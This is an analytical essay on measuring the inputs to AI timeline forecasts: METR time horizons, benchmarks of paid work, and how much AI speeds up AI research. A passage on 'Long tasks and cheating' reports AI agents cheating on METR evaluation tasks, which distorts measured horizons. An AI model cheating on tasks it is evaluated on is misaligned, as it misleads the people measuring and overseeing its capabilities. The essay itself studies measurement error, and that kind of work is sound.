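| Time since the start | Horizon with steady doubling | Horizon with each doubling 8% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.8 hours | 9.0 hours | 1.02 |
| 12 months | 25 hours | 30 hours | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 70 hours | 127 hours | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 198 hours | 711 hours | 3.6 |

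After a year the two curves differ by a factor of about 1.2. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. That interval is for the 50% horizon, but it shows the precision METR could reach near the ceiling. If it is a 95% interval, one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.6, so the difference after a year is less than half a standard deviation. A single measurement of the same precision would not clearly separate the curves until about two years had passed. By then, AI on the faster curve would be only three months from a one-year horizon.

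The comparison also assumes that forecasters know the initial doubling time. If they don't, a rapid rise could mean either that doublings are getting easier or that they were short from the beginning. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line with the same endpoints as the faster curve differs from it by at most about 8% over the first year and about 55% over two years. Comparing systems on the same tasks cancels some errors, so the problem is somewhat less severe than the intervals suggest, but changes in the tasks between releases bring those errors back.

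Even a clear bend in the chart would not be enough to infer the growth factor. AI Futures Project lists AI speeding up research as a separate reason for the trend to bend upwards, and slower growth in compute, data or labour as a reason for it to bend downwards. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The horizon could therefore show a similar acceleration even if each doubling still took as much effective compute as before.

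The opposite error is also possible. If each doubling of the horizon needed 8% less effective compute than the last, but effective compute also grew 8% more slowly over each doubling, the chart would still show a steady trend. To separate these cases, researchers have to relate the horizon to effective compute instead of time, which they can do only as accurately as they know the rate of algorithmic progress.

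One measurement settles little, as an episode from 2025 shows. In *tdko's Shortform*, a reader replying to tdo (2025) called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from AI Futures Project. That curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025, and the reader didn't expect any AI to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The prediction was probably right, since Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes in November. But if Naam's reading is correct, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted.

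In 2025 titotal criticised the accelerating curve in the group's earlier model. He argued that it fitted past horizons poorly, had been given little justification, and largely determined the forecast whatever the starting data. The last point follows from the mathematics, because when d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time (4 / 0.08, or 50 months, in the example). Starting from a horizon of one second instead of 3.1 hours would delay a one-year horizon from 37 months to 91 with steady doubling, but only from 27 months to about 43 if each doubling were 8% shorter than the last.

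AI Futures Project argues in its defence, without relying on past data, that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which steady doubling never allows. It concedes that the argument is confusing and depends on what a very long horizon means. Lifland's overall median for the Automated Coder is mid-2032, later than the late 2030 his version of the model gave in December 2025, mainly because the model may contain mistakes and data may run short.

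The historical evidence favours titotal. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But the argument for accelerating growth is about where the curve ends, and a gradual acceleration could have gone undetected over that period. An infinite horizon at some unknown date also doesn't imply that each doubling should already be getting easier, or by how much. A value such as 0.92 therefore remains a judgement, and forecasters should give substantial probability to values near 1.

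### Long tasks and cheating

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Adding long tasks makes the horizon estimates more precise. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. On a log scale, the standard deviation shrank by about 40%.

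However, detecting a factor of 1.2 would take far more tasks. For the gap between the curves after one year to equal two standard deviations, METR would have to cut the error of the Mythos Preview estimate to about a fifth of its present size. If the error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, METR would need about 22 times as many long tasks, or nearly 700. If three people each spent 16 hours on every task, their combined time would be about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 working years, not counting failed attempts. Even then, METR could detect the factor only if the starting horizon and initial doubling time were already known.

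Timing how long people take to complete tasks becomes impractical well before the horizons at which forecasters expect an Automated Coder. A person would need a year to attempt a year-long task once, and a horizon that doubles every four months would grow eightfold in that time. Evaluators can estimate how long such tasks take or use records of completed projects, but either approach adds errors that more AI runs cannot reduce.

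Cheating by agents is another source of error. In June 2026 METR obtained three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the agent cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. An evaluator might count such a run as a failure because the agent broke the rules, count it as a success because the agent may have been able to do the task honestly, or discard it. Suppose that an agent passes half of its runs on tasks of a certain length, but cheated in a fifth of those passes. Rescoring them as failures lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, this halves the horizon, which is equivalent to four months of progress in the example.

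If cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer or AI gets more capable, it also distorts the trend. Publishing the horizon under every scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least lets forecasters check whether the doubling time depends on the rule.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. People and AI agents receive the same self-contained instructions, so the time people take is closer to that of a new employee or freelancer than to that of someone who knows the project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses other differences that METR itself lists: the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few severely penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence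 about how soon AI will replace knowledge workers.

If real work is harder than the benchmark by a constant factor, the horizon still measures the rate of progress correctly, and forecasts only need to require a longer horizon. The horizon's value for forecasting therefore depends largely on whether that factor stays constant. METR examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

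Records from AI companies suggest that the gap is large and may be growing. Naam calculates 80% horizons on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index to METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He says METR had expected experts to be perhaps 10 times as fast as its human testers, which would explain only part of the difference. If these ratios hold, a one-year horizon on real work corresponds to 33 to 41 years on METR's scale. A forecaster who wants AI to complete year-long real projects before calling it an Automated Coder should then choose a horizon requirement much closer to Lifland's than to Kokotajlo's.

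OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. On the same curves, however, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

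The calculation is rough, particularly for the 80% horizon, which lies well outside the range of the data. The mix of tasks researchers give to agents may also have changed. Still, the calculation shows that a forecaster could find either rapid or slow progress in the same records, depending on the success rate they choose. METR reports very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, so if the two diverge on actual work, benchmark trends would be a poor guide to when companies can stop checking an agent's output.

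Success also varies greatly by the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. The November tests at METR showed a similar weakness in judgement. When AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. This weakness matters less for an Automated Coder than for the AI Futures Model's later milestones, which require research taste.

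### What further measurement could narrow

The present doubling time is the easiest input for researchers to measure more precisely. It already has an interval of roughly 20% either way, and METR could narrow it by fixing in advance which kinds of task count, testing every leading system on the same ones, and adding long tasks that people have actually completed. Faster testing would also help, since METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a new system and had not published horizons for several recent systems by August 2026. In the steady-doubling example, halving the error in the doubling time would remove about 13 months² of variance for a one-year requirement and 41 for a 125-year one. Both are well below the 90 or so that learning the growth factor or the requirement exactly would remove.

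The growth factor d is a poor target for measurement over the next year or so. Horizon data can rule out extreme values, such as those that predict a tenfold rise within months, but 0.92 and 1 will remain hard to tell apart until the difference has already affected the date. A more promising approach is to train a family of AI systems with the same recipe at several compute budgets and measure the horizon of each. If the first doubling takes 0.4 OOMs of effective compute and d is 0.92, the fifth takes 0.29 OOMs. Five doublings would take 1.7 OOMs in total, compared with 2.0 if d were 1. This difference is still small, but changes in algorithms and research speed would not obscure it.

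Testing AI alone can't establish the horizon required for an Automated Coder, because the requirement concerns what a company can do without its coding staff. Companies could narrow the estimate indirectly by recording each new AI system's benchmark horizon and how much coding work still needs people. These records would also show whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is stable. Forecasters do seem to respond to evidence of uplift, Kwa's preferred alternative. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that METR's November findings about Anthropic's speed of research led many people to reconsider their timelines, and that AI Futures Project published new forecasts in response.

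## Measuring the share of cognitive tasks AI can already do

Time horizons measure how difficult a task AI can complete, but the Full Takeoff Model depends on how much of the economy's work AI could take over. Nobody can observe the compute required for AI to do all cognitive tasks until AI reaches that milestone, but researchers could observe the effective compute at which AI first does 20% of them, possibly years earlier. Adding the effective FLOP gap between 20% and 100% gives the full requirement, so the forecast no longer has to start from an estimate of the human brain's compute.

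Davidson's 20% is a share of 2020 pay, and it counts only tasks that AI can "readily perform", meaning companies could profitably adopt AI for them within a year. To "readily automate" those tasks, companies also need enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so part of a plumber's work counts. World GDP is about $100 trillion and about half of it pays for labour, so AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

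### From 20% to a date

If AI had just reached 20% of cognitive tasks and effective compute kept growing 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs), Davidson's best guess of a 4-OOM gap between 20% and full automation would put full automation 3.7 years away. It would be 0.9 years away with a gap of 1 OOM, 7.4 years with 8 OOMs (the top of the range he considers plausible), and 8.3 years with about 9 OOMs (his upper bound). These figures leave out AI's help with research and any slowdown in compute growth.

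Observing another level of automation would also give a date, if the model's curve between that level and 100% is right. The model's code places each level below full automation by a fixed multiple of the gap. The table shows the result for a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | OOMs below full automation | Years to full automation at 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4 | 5.0 |
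| 10% | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.1 |

A forecaster who believed AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks when the true figure was 5% would expect full automation 1.3 years too early. Using a gap of 4 OOMs when the true gap was 8 would cause an error of 3.7 years. Most of the uncertainty left after an observation would therefore come from the gap.

The lower part of the curve is partly a modelling convenience. Going from 1% to 20% takes 1.9 OOMs on this curve, about half as many as going from 20% to 100%. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, however, Davidson expects the first step to take roughly as many OOMs as the second, or more. If AI took two years to go from 1% to 20%, then at the same rate of growth it would reach 100% in about four more years on the code's curve, but in two or less on Davidson's stated view.

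### When a wider gap brings the date forward

A wider gap can make full automation arrive earlier or later, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs lowers the 20% point from 10³² to 10²⁹ FLOP. AI then starts to help with research and attract investment earlier, so full automation also arrives earlier. But if researchers have observed the 20% point at 10³² FLOP, the same widening raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and it arrives later.

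Entering such an observation into the model takes some care. A critic who examined the code found that a wider gap stretches the curve below 20% as well as above it. In the example just given, the 20% point stays at 10³², but the 5% point falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Because the model assumes that investors recognise AI's potential at 6% automation, this change moves their reaction about 2.5 years earlier, even though the forecaster has only changed her mind about the hardest tasks.

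The critic then rewrote the curve so that the points below 20% depend only on the 20% point. Investors' reaction then stayed fixed, and the time from 20% to full automation rose from about 8.6 years to 11. If the 20% point stays at 10³² and the gap almost disappears, full automation arrives a little over a year earlier in the original code and 3.4 years earlier in the rewritten code. Anyone using an observed 20% point should make a similar change.

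Even with a fixed requirement, a wider gap makes the forecast date earlier only if nothing else changes. The obstacles that make later tasks hard to automate might also limit how far AI can make up for scarce human labour on the remaining tasks. When the critic combined a gap of 7 OOMs with stronger bottlenecks of this kind and did not let longer thinking replace training, the model gave a later date for the same requirement.

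### The evidence for the gap

Davidson describes his estimate of the gap as a guess weakly informed by evidence from machine learning and biology.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | Scaling it up 300-fold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, would not have reached 20%, and the requirement is 10³⁶ | Below 9 OOMs |
| Scaling of language models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 OOMs |
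| Brain size | A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 | About 2 OOMs |
| Training for long tasks | The hardest tasks may need training in which AI thinks for a month per data point instead of ten seconds | Above 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | If companies struggle to hand over single tasks, the first 20% may come shortly before the rest | Smaller |

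In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer rates the problems with this evidence as severe. Some of it concerns variation within one field, such as the compute that separates a weak Go player from a champion. The reviewer would give more weight to comparisons between fields, because the gap depends on how much harder some paid tasks are for AI than others, and AI passed the whole human range in some fields before it entered that range in others. Extrapolations of language models' scores, for instance, suggest that the models will master some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others.

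The reviewer also objects to averaging, because someone with several lower bounds should use the highest. The benchmark comparison gives a lower bound because real jobs vary more than language benchmarks do, and the comparison with brain size gives another, which may be very loose. The bounds might also add up. If the hardest tasks need a kind of training that takes 4 OOMs more compute, the total could exceed 8 OOMs.

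If the reviewer is right, 4 OOMs is close to the minimum, and the range in the earlier example narrows from 0.9–8.3 years to 3.7–8.3 years. But these lower bounds cover only ability, while the definition also requires that organisations can put AI to use within a year. If organisations find that difficult for single tasks, AI may be well above the ability those tasks require by the time it reaches 20%, so the gap could still be small.

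Even weak evidence has already changed the estimate. Davidson inferred from AI's market value, then $10 billion to $100 billion, that it could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He therefore resampled the inputs of any simulation in which AI could already do more than 1% of tasks in the economy or 5% of those in research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. At growth of 12x a year, the smaller gap would take about eight months less to cross.

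### Benchmarks of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI on work samples from 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared AI's work with a human's without being told which was which. The best AI, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. This 2025 result probably understates what current AI can do.

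The 47.6% doesn't measure the share of tasks AI can do, because AI could get about that score whether it could do nearly all the tasks or only half. If AI did every task exactly as well as the experts, graders would still prefer the human's version about half the time. AI that clearly won on half the tasks and produced unusable work on the rest would get a similar score. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each AI, so results for individual tasks would help to distinguish these cases, though imperfectly, because human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

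*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) applies a stricter test to 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done the work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI passes only if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but AI fails almost every project, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

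The best AI passed 2.5% of projects at launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The testers gave these three systems better supporting software, so the increase does not come from the models alone.

The pass rate counts every project equally, whereas the definition of the 20% point weights tasks by value. A rate of 15.8% is about 38 projects. If each cost the median $200, together they would make up only about 5% of the $144,000 total for all projects. The index also covers just 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming and work that requires interaction with people. The first exclusion probably lowers the score,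 and the second probably raises it.

The two benchmarks appeared at about the same time, but their best scores were 47.6% and 2.5%. On the Full Takeoff Model's curve, with a gap of 4 OOMs, those shares are 3.3 OOMs apart, or about three years at 12x a year. The sampling error from using only 240 projects equals about two months, so the choice of tasks and pass mark matters far more than the number of tasks.

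Newer AI also gets very different scores on different benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks in 55 sub-industries. The best AI passes 45.9%, and the next four pass between 41.8% and 43.4%, too close to rank on so few tasks. Evaluators can verify the outcome of every task, which makes scoring more reliable but probably favours AI, because developers can train it on similar tasks.

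Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't expect the scores to show that AI can do whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. GDPval's instructions, for example, contain all the context, and AI did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left some out. GDPval also omits communication with other people and work that relies on unwritten knowledge.

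These benchmarks measure capability, not adoption. A company still has to check AI's work, and checking can use up much of the time AI saves. GDPval's tasks take seven hours on average, and graders took over an hour to make each comparison. AI could therefore pass a benchmark without meeting the "readily" part of the definition.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) comes closer to measuring a share because it covers a wider selection of tasks. Workers rated AI's output on 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the researchers counted a rating of at least 7 as a success. But they had first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which it estimated that AI would save at least 10% of the time, so the success rate applies only to those tasks. Suppose the selected tasks account for 60% of the pay for cognitive work and AI succeeds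 at half of them. The overall share is then 30% if AI can do none of the rejected tasks and 70% if it can do all of them. Testing a random sample of the rejected tasks would narrow this range cheaply.

### Usage records and surveys of firms

Usage records capture some of what benchmarks leave out, because people tend to stop using AI when it takes more time than it saves. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, to O*NET tasks. This shows which kinds of work people use AI for, but not whether AI replaces them. Someone who asks for a first draft, rewrites half of it and checks the rest still does much of the task. The index also covers only one company's customers, who may not resemble the workforce.

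Surveys of firms cover the economy more evenly but measure something further from the model's input. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. A firm that drafts one newsletter with AI and a firm that automates all its customer service would both answer yes. If 20% of equally sized firms each used AI for 1% of their work, AI would be doing 0.2% of all work.

Adoption can also lag far behind capability. Patwardhan and colleagues argue for testing AI directly because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Usage data and surveys can overstate the share of tasks AI can do by counting people who use it without handing over the task, or understate it by missing tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried to give it. Asking firms how many hours people still spend on a task, including time spent checking AI's work, would be more useful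 than asking whether they use AI.

Another difficulty is that the tasks change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A benchmark built from older projects would gradually stop representing what clients pay for.

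Updating the weights creates a different problem, because a task loses weight when AI makes it cheaper. If AI takes over 20 of 100 equally paid tasks and lowers their price by 90%, the automated share is 20% by the old weights but only 2 out of 82, or 2.4%, by the new ones. Fixed weights avoid this but ignore new tasks that AI cannot do. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice of year matters. Statisticians could also publish the share under both fixed and current weights.

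### What a usable measure would need

A better measure would start with a random sample of cognitive tasks from the whole economy, including the cognitive parts of physical jobs, and weight them by pay in a fixed year. Workers would supply the materials they had and the instructions they were given, even if those were vague. AI would pass a task only if an employer would accept its work and the saving exceeded the cost of running the AI, checking its output and changing how people work. Researchers would have to keep the tasks secret and test successive AI systems on the same ones.

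Repeated measurements also give the remaining time directly. On the Full Takeoff Model's curve, the distance from 20% to 100% of tasks is 2.8 times the distance from 5% to 20%. If AI took 1.3 years to go from 5% to 20%, it would take another 3.7 years to reach 100% at the same rate of growth in effective compute. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of algorithmic progress, because a constant error in the growth of effective compute cancels out.

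The Remote Labor Index can serve as a rough trial. Scores on it rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, which implies another 26 months to reach 100% on the code's curve. If the distance from 1% to 20% equals the distance from 20% to 100%, as Davidson thinks possible, the remaining time falls to about 13 months. The gap between these estimates shows how much they depend on the curve's shape. Neither is a sound forecast, even for freelance projects, because some of the gain came from better supporting software.

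Sampling error would be a minor problem for a well-designed study. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a 20% share is 1.3 percentage points. Because some tasks account for much more pay than others, the sample might be only as informative as 500 equally weighted tasks, which raises the standard error to 1.8 points. Errors of this size at 5% and 20% would make the estimated remaining time uncertain by about 12%. The shape of the curve is a much larger source of error. Since the two versions above differ by a factor of two, a standard deviation of 50% for the remaining time seems reasonable.

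Together these errors come to about 1.9 years in the 3.7-year example. The gap is currently put at 1 to 8 OOMs, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 years if that range is a 95% interval and 2.5 years if it is an 80% interval. The study would remove 1.2 years² of variance in the first case and 4.1 in the second, by the formula for noisy measurements. If researchers knew the shape of the curve, it would remove 2.6 and 6.2 years² in the same two cases.

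Testing older AI systems on the same tasks would give several points on the lower part of the curve without waiting for new systems. The upper part can't be measured until AI can do more of the work. A measurement when AI can do 35% of tasks would provide the first evidence about that part, and full automation would then be about 2.9 years away on the code's curve.

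## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Automating AI research affects the forecast date more than automating most other work, because it changes how fast AI itself improves. Published figures for this effect describe four different quantities:

1. The automation fraction f is the share of research tasks, weighted by the time people would spend on them, that AI can do.
2. The labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work a research staff gets done.
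3. The research speed-up is the factor by which total research output rises, given the compute available for experiments.
4. The acceleration in capability is how much faster AI improves, including the improvement that comes from larger training runs.

The numbers usually shrink from labour uplift onwards, so a fourfold labour uplift is compatible with only slightly faster progress.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

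Kwa's research note for METR calculates labour uplift as 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of work automated. This formula assumes that automated tasks take people no time. Suppose AI takes over half the work in a 100-hour project, but people spend 10 hours checking what it does. The project still needs 60 hours of people's time, so the uplift is 1.67x instead of 2x. The formula also assumes that people can switch tasks freely, so when AI takes over a programmer's coding, the programmer must be just as useful at designing experiments. Both assumptions raise the estimated uplift.

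Kwa assumes that human tasks remain a complete bottleneck, which lowers the estimated speedup from automating a given share of tasks. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between coding tasks, and under that assumption, automating half of them could raise output up to 2.8-fold. A reported uplift of 4x therefore implies 75% automation under Kwa's assumption but could mean only 60% under the AI Futures Model's.

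The table shows the rest of the chain for several automation fractions. It uses Kwa's starting growth rates of 5x a year for software and 2.6x for compute, and the middle of his ranges for the returns to labour. For simplicity, it treats 5x as the rate without AI's help.

| Research tasks automated | Labour uplift | Research speed-up | Acceleration in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.04x |
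| 50% | 2x | 1.16x | 1.10x |
| 75% | 4x | 1.34x | 1.21x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.62x | 1.39x |
| 99% | 100x | 2.63x | 2.02x |

Most of the gain is lost between labour and research output. Some more is lost in the last step, because AI researchers don't make training runs grow faster than their current 2.6x a year. Diminishing returns then reduce the gain over time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress can also stall if AI helps with only some kinds of algorithm. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use one unit of compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, a gain of 1.8x. Further work on that process can never bring the gain above 2x.

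### How far compute for experiments limits the gain

How much additional labour increases research output depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Additional researchers achieve nothing without additional compute when σ is 0, while either input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into research effort F:

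F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the weight of compute. Kwa's model corresponds to σ = 1, and the AI Futures Model's median σ is about 0.87. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with labour's weight at 23.5%, the middle of Kwa's range.

| Elasticity σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 4-fold | Labour rises 100-fold |
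|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.13x | 1.21x | 1.30x |
| 0.87 | 1.17x | 1.35x | 2.3x |
| 1 | 1.18x | 1.39x | 3.0x |
| 2.58 | 1.21x | 1.56x | 12.5x |

While the labour uplift is small, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is near zero. It matters greatly once AI does nearly all the research, so it affects the last years before full automation and the years after much more than the next year or two.

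Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, a company that could easily substitute compute for people should have bought much more of it per employee. The companies did, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so each near-frontier experiment took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments as the input instead, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

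The data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and many of the wages and compute prices are partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could, especially in the version based on experiments.

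The best test would be to randomly vary research teams' labour and compute, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, doubling labour multiplies progress by between 1.13 and 1.21 for every elasticity of 0.5 or more in the table, and no manager could reliably distinguish between those values. Asking about a hundredfold increase would distinguish the elasticities better, but managers have no experience of one.

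### Trials with software developers

Randomized trials are the most direct way to measure labour uplift. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

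Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. That means they thought they had worked at 1.25x their speed without AI when they had actually worked at 0.84x, so they overestimated the effect by almost half. The trial covered experts working in familiar code with the AI of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about later AI. The overestimate is more relevant now, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people.

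METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

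A trial can miss most of the speedup if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer submits tasks that would take 80 hours without AI, and AI saves 4% of that time. She withholds one task that AI would shorten from 20 hours to 2. The measured uplift is 1.04x, but the uplift over all her work is 1.27x. This bias grows as AI improves, because developers become reluctant to do more of their tasks without it.

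The time developers spend on each task has become harder to record. Some worked on other things while an agent was running, and one never finished any of the tasks that prohibited AI. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Fixed tasks would prevent people from withholding tasks they dislike, but wouldn't show how AI changes what people choose to work on.

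### Surveys and companies' own figures

Because trials have become difficult, most evidence from 2026 is self-reported or comes from AI companies' records. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The two answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has not gained a week's worth of value if she would never have built it otherwise.

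Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling* reports that the median respondent to a METR survey claimed to work three times as fast with AI but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. METR (2026) separately analyzed transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x on tasks done with a coding agent. It treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on true uplift, for much the same reason.

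Counting output avoids some of the problems of relying on memory, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to check. To cope, the company reduced the share of changes reviewed by at least one person from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

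Anthropic has also run into the bottleneck behind the 1 / (1 − f) formula. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits the company's pace. An 80% share of code therefore doesn't imply a fivefold uplift.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring f. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate instance of Claude graded AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

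Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI may do large parts of the task under close direction, and none was at AL5. These figures are self-reported, and an AI made by the same company did the grading.

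Readers can't calculate an uplift from the index unless Anthropic also reports how much human time tasks at each level still need. Suppose the shares refer to the time people would have spent without AI, AL4 tasks still need 10% of their original time, and tasks below AL3 need all of it. The uplift is then 1.6x if AL3 tasks need 80% of their original time and 3.9x if they need 20%.

The rise from 1% to 26% is also weak evidence of how quickly uplift grew. For example, AI might count as "leading" a task whenever people do less than a quarter of the original work. If the human share fell from 30% to 20% on every task, the index would jump from 0% to 100%, but uplift would rise only from 3.3x to 5x.

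OpenAI's figures for agents' success on research tasks avoid this threshold. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, but this does not mean that AI has automated 46% of such work, because someone still has to find and repair the failures. The figures are also OpenAI's own estimates.

Anthropic's staff gave the highest estimate of uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 researchers, reported by the news site gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview increased output about fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that such surveys rarely produce calibrated answers. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking how much research could accelerate before AI automates all of it.

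### How much uplift a self-sustaining acceleration needs

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's contribution would be large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

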